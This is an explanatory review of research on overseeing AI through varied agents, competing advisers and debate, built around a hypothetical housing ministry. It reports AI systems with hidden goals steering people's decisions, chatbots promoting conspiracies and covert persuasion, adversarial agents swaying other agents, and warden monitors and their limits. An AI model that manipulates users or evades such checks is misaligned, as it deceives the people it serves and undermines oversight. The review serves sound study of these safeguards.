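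The researchers recorded a change of opinion when an index of stability fell below a threshold. The index gave a weight of 40% to how a comment's meaning related to the recent discussion, 30% to changes in emotional tone and 30% to changes in the complexity of the text. They attributed the change to a red agent if it closely followed a red agent's comment with a related meaning, or if the two participants' comments had shifted in step.

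The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, and the human challenger influenced only a few of them, on particular topics. These models' comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning. The open models often changed their opinions, mainly under the red agents' influence, and their comments formed more than twelve clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience, reasoning that a population with many views is less likely to settle on one harmful view. A statement from the senior author's university, King's College London, adds that the proprietary models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already off course (*Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, 2026).

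The comparison between the groups is weak because one human argued with the proprietary models, while two AI models argued with the open ones. The open models might have changed their opinions more often because they were open, because they had twice as many challengers, or because models are more easily influenced by other models than by people. According to the supplement, the second AI challenger probably explains some of the greater variability. The researchers would have needed to use the same challengers in both groups to separate these causes.

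The classification of the models adds to the uncertainty. The proprietary group included LLaMA and Mistral, whose developers have released many models for anyone to download. The supplement's list of open models omits several that appear in the open group's results, including openchat and Mistral-OpenOrca.

The index is also a loose measure of opinion. Tone and complexity together make up 60% of it, so a shorter, gloomier comment defending the same view could count as a change of opinion. The researchers define neurodivergence in terms of different objective functions, but they assigned goals by prompting models to play roles. The debates therefore provide little evidence about agents with lastingly different goals.

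Even a perfect measure of changing opinions would not show that a population resists domination. The red agents influenced most of the open models, and two of them, Qwen and dolphin-phi, often accepted the red agents' arguments. That looks more like vulnerability to a persuasive agent than protection from one. If the ministry's cost reviewer revised its estimates whenever another system pushed hard enough, a biased system could capture the decision by persisting. The reported results also cover only what the agents wrote. No agent tried to take control of anything, so the results don't show whether the others could have stopped it.

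Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues have a point about rigidity, since a stubborn system with bad aims would be hard to correct. But a system that is useful as a check should change its position when given good evidence, or an instruction from someone authorized to give it, and otherwise hold firm. The experiment did not compare good arguments with bad ones, so it cannot be used to tell a correctable agent from a gullible one.

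### How a varied population comes to agree

Even if a population starts out varied, its members may copy each other until they agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) tested whether this happens when the agents have no reason to agree, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. They randomly assigned each agent one of two opinions, neither better than the other. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it every other agent's current opinion and asked it to choose again. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

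Most of the models tended to follow the majority, and a single formula described nearly all of them. Let *m* be the first option's lead as a fraction of the group, so that *m* is 1 if everyone supports it, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if nobody supports it. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and *β* is the "majority force", the strength of the tendency to follow the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

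Suppose that 60 agents out of 100 support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0, the next agent is equally likely to choose either option. If *β* is 1, the agent chooses the first option about 60% of the time, which maintains the existing split. If *β* is 3.5, it does so about 80% of the time, so the majority tends to grow until all the agents agree. A group of *N* agents reaches full agreement quickly once *β* exceeds about half the natural logarithm of *N*, or roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

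For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, and they also share more of their errors, so capability seems to threaten variety in two ways.

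These results come from old models, and the researchers ran the full simulation with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents only once. Every group consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiment shows how quickly near-identical agents can stop disagreeing about an arbitrary choice, but not what agents with different goals would do. Following the majority is also harmless when neither option is better. De Marzo told Öz that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place" for cooperation among agents.

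According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release on the study, the same team has since found that groups of agents can agree completely on wrong decisions, even if each agent behaves well alone. In simulations of this kind with nine models, each agent's choice depended on the influence of the majority and on the model's own leaning towards one position. A few adversarial agents could push a population past a tipping point, and the population did not recover after those agents stopped. Agents with strongly different leanings might resist the majority for longer, which is the best argument for giving them different goals, but the majority could still overwhelm them.

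The size of a group can matter as much as its members. In 2025, Ashery and colleagues studied how conventions form in populations of language models, and Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, note that groups of only tens of agents can develop social conventions. They also found that groups of the same model, doing the same task, can reach opposite outcomes just because one group is larger. According to Quadir's summary for City St George's, University of London, a larger group can amplify a bias, create one that no individual had, or choose the opposite of what each agent would choose alone. If a ministry tests five agents together and then deploys fifty, the test may therefore not show how the larger group will behave.

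Well-behaved agents do not reliably correct the others either. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied "AI organizations", groups of agents that work towards a common goal. On 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software team, these groups achieved business goals better than single agents but complied less well with ethical specifications. Agents working on a narrow part of a task dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole task, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. This undermines the assumption that the better agents in a population will restrain the worse ones, though it does not refute agentic neurodivergence, because these agents shared a goal.

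### Diverse teams and dangerous counterweights

The case for variety is stronger when agents differ in their methods. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* gives three reasons to expect diverse teams to make more discoveries than a single powerful model. Such teams explore more possible solutions, since one agent can often make progress where another gets stuck. They are slower to settle on a promising but wrong answer. They can also divide incompatible jobs, with some agents staying close to the evidence while others pursue unlikely ideas.

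The paper uses the history of stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of settling on an answer too early. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether excess acid or a bacterial infection caused ulcers. An influential mid-twentieth-century study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most of the field stopped pursuing that explanation. A few researchers continued to investigate infection and eventually found decisive evidence for it. A more uniform field might have abandoned the correct explanation.

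*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* recommends keeping some groups of AI agents apart to preserve this kind of dissent. For example, one group might publish a finished result, and another might try to replicate it without seeing how the first group worked. The paper also recommends rewarding agents for different and partly conflicting objectives, and using models with different training data or architectures. Asking a single model to play devil's advocate adds less variety, because the model will usually have the same gaps in its knowledge when it acts as a critic.

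This argument is about discovery and applies only partly to safety. The ulcer researchers disagreed about the cause, but they all wanted to find it, and better evidence could settle the question. Agents with different values may keep disagreeing no matter how much evidence they share. A failed hypothesis in research also usually wastes only time, while an agent that can approve contracts or move money could do serious damage before anyone overruled it.

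For that reason, an agent with bad aims is dangerous even if its designers intend it as a counterweight. It could do harm directly, or win over the agents it was supposed to balance, as the red agents did in the debates. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, suggests that misaligned but non-hostile systems could neutralise unfriendly ones. But if nobody can verify that a system is aligned, it is hard to see how anyone could verify that it is not hostile and will stay that way. If people can gather good enough evidence about hostility, they can also gather evidence about alignment, and the case for deliberately building misaligned agents is much weaker.

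Designers can reduce the hazard by limiting what a counterweight can do. A contrarian agent that can only write objections for a human to read is much safer than one that can block payments, although it may still mislead the reader. Designers can also give agents goals that are legitimate but incomplete. The ministry could ask one agent to minimise tenants' bills, another to minimise flood risk and a third to protect the public finances. The flood-risk agent would object to the estate on the flood plain, and none of the agents would need a harmful aim. A theorem about competing advisers formalises a related idea by requiring some weighted average of the advisers' preferences to be close to the user's.

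Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard human misuse as the main danger from AI. Different goals offer little protection against misuse by a vendor that supplies all three agents and can rewrite their goals.

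## Competing AI advisers

If rival vendors supply the ministry's advisers, no single owner can rewrite all their goals. Each vendor may still slant its advice, but it has to take into account what the ministry could hear from the others. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a user can do almost as well with several biased AI advisers as with one that shares all her aims. The value of this protection depends on how much a biased adviser can influence people.

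### How far one adviser can move opinion

In text conversations, AI systems now persuade people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed a British policy with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Randomly chosen people moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

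The advantage seems to come from the number of claims the AI systems made, which was about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

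When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But even a temporary effect may influence a decision made soon after the conversation, such as a minister signing a contract the same afternoon. In the fourth experiment, which asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity straight after the conversation, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

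People rarely have such conversations by chance. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. Expressed as votes on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

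The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the chatbot's small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention may persuade less than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it.

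An AI adviser in the housing ministry would have many more chances to influence officials, who would ask it about housing every day, and it could choose which figures they saw. But Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same prompts repeatedly and look for a change. The ministry could make a similar comparison on every question by also asking a second vendor's adviser.

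### When a second adviser answers the first

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a second AI conversation argues the opposite of the first. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points among other participants when it argued against it. The two effects were about equally strong, so the truth had no clear advantage on average.

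Participants who had heard the case for the conspiracy then talked to a second copy of the model, which rebutted the false claims the first had made. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The researchers helped the correction by telling participants that the first AI had misled them and by always putting the correction last. If the ministry used two rival vendors, each would accuse the other of misleading it, and nobody would tell the ministry which was right.

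Rules about honesty can affect which AI adviser is more persuasive. When Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. An honest adviser may therefore have an advantage over rivals that must also be accurate, but not over rivals that can invent evidence.

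A second adviser can also warn the user during a conversation with the first. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make decisions with help from an AI system, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In half of the scenarios, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the weaker candidate, and it succeeded 65.4% of the time. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but could not block anything. For them, the AI's success rate was 30.4%, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the one it monitored.

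The warden reduced successful steering by 45 percentage points in the investment scenario but only 19 in the hiring scenario, where the result was not statistically significant. It also raised false alarms. When the warden was present, participants with an honest adviser made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden tended to flag ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. The warden had no agenda of its own, so the experiment supports adding a neutral monitor more than it supports adding a competing adviser.

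Adding advisers brings diminishing returns. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time. People who saw three models' advice were more accurate than those who saw one, but five were no better than three. When the models largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

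People may also ignore disagreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), users saw separate assessments that an AI system had made from different kinds of data. Agreement made users more likely to follow the AI, but disagreement did not change their decisions, even though it could have helped them spot errors. One reason may be that the interface did not explain what a disagreement meant.

A smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), compared balanced chatbots with one-sided ones among 83 people. Of the participants whose chatbots always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those with balanced chatbots and 33% of those whose chatbots reinforced their views. This fits the idea that hearing both sides makes each less persuasive, but each group had fewer than 30 people.

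None of these experiments let two advisers with opposed hidden aims compete on equal terms for the same person's decision. Formal debate before a judge comes closer. The evidence so far suggests that a second adviser can undo much of the first one's influence, especially if the second is honest and the person has a reason to believe it.

### What a single biased adviser reveals

While the experiments measured particular chatbots, economists study what an adviser with its own interests would choose to reveal to a user who knows about those interests and reasons perfectly. In Bayesian persuasion, a model Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, an adviser who knows the facts commits in advance to a rule for what to tell the user. The user knows the rule and does whatever is best given the message, so the adviser can influence that choice only through what it reveals.

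Suppose a vendor advises the ministry on 100 building sites, of which 40 are suitable. The ministry wants to judge each site correctly, and the vendor wants it to approve as many as possible. Without advice, the ministry would reject them all and be right about 60. The vendor's best rule is to recommend all 40 suitable sites and 40 of the unsuitable ones. Each recommended site then has an even chance of being suitable, so the ministry has no reason to refuse it. The ministry now approves 80 sites instead of none, but it is still right about only 60 because 40 of its approvals are mistakes.

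*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) proves that this holds generally for a series of independent yes-or-no questions when the adviser wants as many "yes" answers as possible. If the adviser uses the rule that is best for itself, the user gets no more answers right than she would without advice. If the questions are related, the adviser may not be able to adjust its message about each one separately, and the user can gain, but by no more than half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. In the ministry's case, that would mean at most 80 correct judgements. Because she can always get half the answers right by herself, her score can rise by at most 50%. The paper also gives an example with six related questions in which her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 26%, so the largest possible rise is between about 26% and 50%.

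### The theorem about competing advisers

Collina and colleagues extend the same model to several AI providers and to conversations of many rounds. Their simplest guarantee concerns a user who tries out the providers and then chooses one. The game has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will respond to anything the user might say. A company does roughly this when it releases a model with fixed weights.
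2. The user works out how well she would do, on average, with each provider alone.
3. She picks the best provider for her and uses it for every decision.
4. Her decisions affect everybody, including the providers she did not pick.

The last step means that providers care about what the user does, not whether the user chooses their model. A drug company, for example, profits when a doctor prescribes its drug, no matter whose model recommended it.

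The guarantee depends on the convex hull condition, which requires some weighted average of the providers' preferences to be close to the user's. (The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages.) Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, if she takes action *a* in situation *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be provider *i*'s utility. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and situation

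|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

No single provider has to be close to the user. Nobody has to know the weights either, as long as suitable weights exist.

Let *V* be the average utility that the user would get from a perfectly aligned adviser. Collina and colleagues prove that she gets at least *V* − 2ε in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. The proof works by contradiction:

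1. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user gets less than *V* − 2ε.
2. Any provider could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user would then pick that provider and get *V*, so her utility would rise by more than 2ε. The outcome would be the same whichever provider switched.
3. The weighted average of the providers' utilities stays within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant *c*, both before and after the switch. If her utility rises by more than 2ε, this average must also rise.
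4. An average can rise only if at least one of the numbers in it rises, so at least one provider would gain by switching. The situation was therefore not an equilibrium.

When advice is bad enough for the user, some provider has a selfish reason to offer better advice. If ε is 0, the user does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

Collina and colleagues also show that a user who consults every provider before each decision gets the same guarantee if a perfectly aligned adviser could have taught her which action was best. A user who does not always choose the best action, but is more likely to choose better ones, gets a weaker guarantee that requires further assumptions about how her information overlaps with the providers'.

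Hearing several opinions does not guarantee a better decision, as Collina and colleagues show with the example of a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of the defendants are guilty, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores only when the judge convicts and the defence lawyer only when she acquits, and their scores add up to hers. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A defendant described as innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge, who acquits when the chances are even, acquits all of them. Her average score is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everybody without listening to either lawyer.

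A prosecutor who takes the defence into account does better by revealing the whole truth, because the judge will then convict the guilty defendants she had been acquitting. The judge's average score rises to 2, the maximum. She benefits because the lawyers respond to each other, and she could not have gained this just by combining what they first told her.

According to Yachbes and Tardos, Gentzkow and Kamenica had already identified conditions under which competing advisers reveal at least as much as advisers who collude. Their work also shows why full disclosure can be stable: if two advisers both reveal everything, neither can hide anything by changing its own rule. But colluding advisers may reveal very little, so comparing competition with collusion does not show how well off the user is. Collina and colleagues use a more demanding standard, comparing competition with perfectly aligned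 advice, but they need the convex hull condition to do so.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Suppose there are two drugs, and each drug's manufacturer supplies a model. Both models score a prescription by the patient's health, exactly as the doctor does, but each adds a bonus *b* if the drug is its maker's. If she must choose one of the two drugs, the average of the models' scores includes a bonus of *b*/2 for each drug. This bonus is the same for both options, so it does not affect her choice, and the constant *c* can remove it. ε is then 0, and the doctor can do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

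Now let the doctor also prescribe nothing, an option that the original example leaves out.

| Option | Bonus in model A | Bonus in model B | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | *b* | 0 | *b*/2 |
| Drug B | 0 | *b* | *b*/2 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the models now favour prescribing, and subtracting a constant cannot remove a bonus that applies to only some of the options. The best constant to subtract is *b*/4, which leaves an error of *b*/4 for each option, too high for the drugs and too low for no drug. So ε is *b*/4, and the doctor's guarantee falls by 2ε, or *b*/2. If *b* is 0.2, for example, her guarantee is only *V* − 0.1. Unequal weights would increase the error. Adding an insurer's model with the same bonus *b* for not prescribing would restore the full guarantee, because the average bonus would then be *b*/3 for all three options.

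The doctor may lose less than the weaker guarantee allows. If model A recommended its maker's drug to patients who did not need it, company B could offer the same advice without those recommendations. The doctor would prefer that advice, and company B would also gain, because its model's objective includes patients' health but not sales of drug A. Company A could do the same to company B. Competition can therefore still remove the unnecessary prescriptions in this example.

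Competition cannot remove a bias that every model shares, however many models there are. Suppose instead that both models add 0.2 to the value of prescribing either drug. For a patient with a mild illness, the doctor values no drug at 0.5 and a drug at 0.4, but each model values a drug at 0.6. Neither company gains by offering honest advice. If the doctor cannot tell these patients from those who need treatment, and enough of the patients for whom the models recommend a drug do need it, she will overprescribe.

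The models' preferences must also give some weight to patients' health. If each model preferred only whatever increased its own sales, their average preference would include nothing about health and could not resemble the doctor's. Competition might still work without the condition. Collina and colleagues cite a result by Ravindran and Cui that advisers with exactly opposed interests reveal everything in every equilibrium. But that result needs a technical assumption that fails whenever there are more possible situations than actions, as there usually are in medicine and housing.

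### Tests of the convex hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of imperfect advisers come closer to a person's preferences than any single adviser does. In one test, the language model GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the person. They instructed it to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, then made 100 advisers by rewording the instruction. In another test, the target was people's average ratings of films, and the advisers were again one model given 100 differently worded instructions. They looked for the weighting of advisers that best reproduced the target on part of the data, then measured the error on the rest.

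The best combination of all 100 advisers with non-negative weights cut the mean squared error by about 52% for ethics and 75% for films, compared with the best single adviser. Simple averaging did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. The theorem does not require averaging, but a ministry that averaged its advisers' answers should not expect the same benefit. Advisers based on six ethical outlooks or film tastes, such as those of a utilitarian or a fan of action films, gave similar results.

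The ethics test is weak evidence about people, because the advisers were rewordings of the "human" they were meant to match. A third test compared individual Americans' answers to opinion polls with those of nine language models. The best combination of models with non-negative weights was consistently closer to a person's answers than the best single model, and adding models generally reduced the error. This supports the basic idea, but the test covered opinions on public questions, not the incentives of companies with something to sell.

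All three tests also measured average error, while the condition limits the error for every action and situation. The proof needs this limit only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under perfectly aligned advice. Even so, a combination that matches the user well on average could match poorly on the few decisions that matter most to a vendor.

Collina and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the condition to hold in large markets. If every developer aims at the user's preferences and misses at random, the misses tend to average out. With *m* possible actions and *s* possible situations, the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of providers exceeds

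ln(2*ms*/δ) / (2ε²).

For three actions, ten situations, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 355 providers. Fewer may be enough, because the formula covers the worst case, but the ministry has perhaps a dozen leading developers to choose from. The calculation also requires the providers' misses to be independent, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

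The researchers also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six providers. The user's utility never fell below the theorem's limit, even in the worst equilibrium, and was usually higher. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a significant improvement. These games had only a few situations and actions, and the researchers knew every player's preferences.

### What the ministry would need

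The most demanding assumption is that the user knows how well she would do with each provider across all the decisions she faces. Judging providers by how convincing they sound would not work, because people were poor at detecting false claims in the persuasion experiments. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the arguments of the AI that promoted a conspiracy as stronger than those of the AI that debunked one. The ministry could instead ask each vendor's model about old projects whose results it already knows, although a forecast of housing demand may take ten years to check.

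Telling users an adviser's goal may also help. In an experiment where a chatbot argued for positions on British policy, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence. The theorem assumes far more, namely that the user knows every provider's conversation rule and draws the correct conclusions from what she hears.

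Evaluation is also of little use if vendors can change their models afterwards. Collina and colleagues think it is realistic to expect vendors to commit to a model while they release models with fixed weights, but less realistic for agents that remember past sessions and adapt. A ministry could require vendors to keep a tested version unchanged for the length of a contract.

Providers also need access to the same information. In the model, they all observe the same facts, so any one can replace a rival that hides something. If only one vendor has the data on ground conditions, no competitor can offer the ministry honest advice about them. The ministry could reduce this problem by owning the data and giving every adviser the same access.

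Even with good information, real companies may not reach an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that, with several advisers, finding even one adviser's best response to the others is computationally hard in general. The guarantee also covers only changes that one provider makes alone, so it does not rule out coalitions, and it offers little if one company controls most of the market.

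Another limit is that the theorem protects the user's preferences, whoever the user is. If the minister wants to favour developers over tenants, competition will help the minister do that. Different users could in principle benefit from the same set of models, but Collina and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when both sides of a contest have equal access to the most persuasive AI, its suppliers can still gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If the ministry's two vendors both build on one company's model, that company can limit what either vendor recommends.

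Finally, AI vendors have some interests in common. They may compete over which type of housing the ministry should build, but all of them benefit if it keeps buying AI advice instead of employing civil servants who could do the work. They share a bias on that question, so the ministry would need to consult somebody who does not sell AI.

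## AI systems that argue against each other

A ministry that buys advice from two AI vendors can have each system attack the other's reasoning in front of an official, who then decides which is right. Researchers call this debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person picks the winner. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

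Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Developers would reward whichever system won, hoping to teach both to answer honestly. Once trained, the systems would answer questions without debating. But people can also use a debate to check a particular piece of advice, as the ministry would.

### How a critic finds one false step

Suppose an adviser tells an official that repairing 1,024 council houses will cost £41 million, and the official has time to inspect only one house. A second adviser, the critic, thinks the total is wrong.

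1. The adviser splits the houses into two groups of 512 and states a cost for each. The official checks that the two costs add up to £41 million.
2. If the total is false, at least one of the two costs must be false. The critic picks a group whose cost is false.
3. The adviser splits that group in half and states two more costs, and the critic picks again.
4. After ten rounds, one house remains, for which the adviser has claimed £95,000. The official sends a surveyor, who finds £5,000 worth of damage, and the adviser loses.

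The official has checked ten additions and ordered one inspection. Doubling the number of houses would add only one round. An honest adviser would be safe whichever groups the critic picked, because every cost it stated would be true. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers lie below a very large number, and the judge tests only one number, at the end.

### Whether lies are harder to defend than to expose

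Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A critic can refute a false argument by showing that any one of its steps is wrong, so a liar has to defend them all. If the claim is true, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question, but they support it with an analogy from the theory of computation.

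In the analogy, the judge is a program that can do only quick calculations. Its verdict, *H*, is 1 if it accepts a claim and 0 if it does not. With a single adviser, the judge can settle a question *q* if the answer depends only on whether some evidence *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. These questions form a class called NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. With a critic, the judge can also settle questions that depend on whether some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every objection *y*. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the winner of a Go position when the number of turns is limited.

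*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a small part of what the debaters write. But the PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Many political questions also lack a final step that anyone can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of choosing between two immigration policies, where a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer.

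### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The critic in the housing example knew which group's cost was false in every round. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when a critic lacks this knowledge. Suppose an adviser derives a forecast of housing demand from 1,000 linked calculations. The critic has good evidence that the forecast is wrong, so it knows that at least one calculation is wrong, but finding the error would take more computing power than either system has. If the critic challenges a calculation at random, that calculation will probably be sound, and the official will side with the adviser. Saying that there must be a mistake somewhere does not help either, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound forecast.

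Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The adviser can exploit it without knowing where the flaw is. One remedy is to make the adviser spell out every step of the argument in a form that a person could judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument may be far too long even for an AI system to produce.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different remedy, which moves the burden of finding a flaw from the critic to the adviser:

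1. The adviser, now called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The critic, now called the estimator, states how probable it thinks each smaller claim is.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two systems debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

If neither system can locate the flaw in the forecast, the estimator can give low probabilities to the calculations, and the prover cannot reliably say which probability is unreasonable, so the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

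However, an estimator can also defeat a sound argument by slightly doubting many of its steps. Suppose a forecast is right only if 50 independent claims are all true. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 98%, the forecast gets only 36%. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the main claim. A forecast supported by several separate surveys could meet this condition, unlike one that depends on a long chain of delicate inferences.

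The estimator's guarantee does not depend on stability, so when the stability assumption fails, the protocol rejects good advice instead of accepting bad advice. This is usually the safer mistake, except when the rejected advice is a warning. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, caused by defining stability with conditional probabilities, by using the probability of each smaller claim by itself instead.

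In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to follow this protocol on questions about long texts. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, and say the experiment's small scale is not the only cause. But they started from a model with only about a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

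### When the debaters can see what the judge cannot

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer without an opponent. The results depend heavily on whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two systems saw a whole image of a handwritten digit and competed to convince a judge, a simple image classifier, by revealing a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if debaters cannot reveal false evidence.

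In later experiments, debaters argued over questions about a long story that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. That study used longer debates between people, who could quote the story and answer the judge's questions, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found gains with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to win debates raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points.

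A gullible judge can make consultancy look worse than it is. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, mentions an AI judge that believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. The judge in the 2024 training study was better calibrated, but debate was still the only format in which stronger advisers made it significantly more accurate.

In these experiments, debate may help mainly by showing the judge the relevant passage, since its advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. That could still be useful to a ministry whose officials cannot read every ground survey, but they would need a way to check that the quotations were genuine.

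### When the debaters are only more capable

Debate is less likely to help a judge who can see all the evidence but is worse than the debaters at reasoning about it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reached the same conclusion in its summary of the research.

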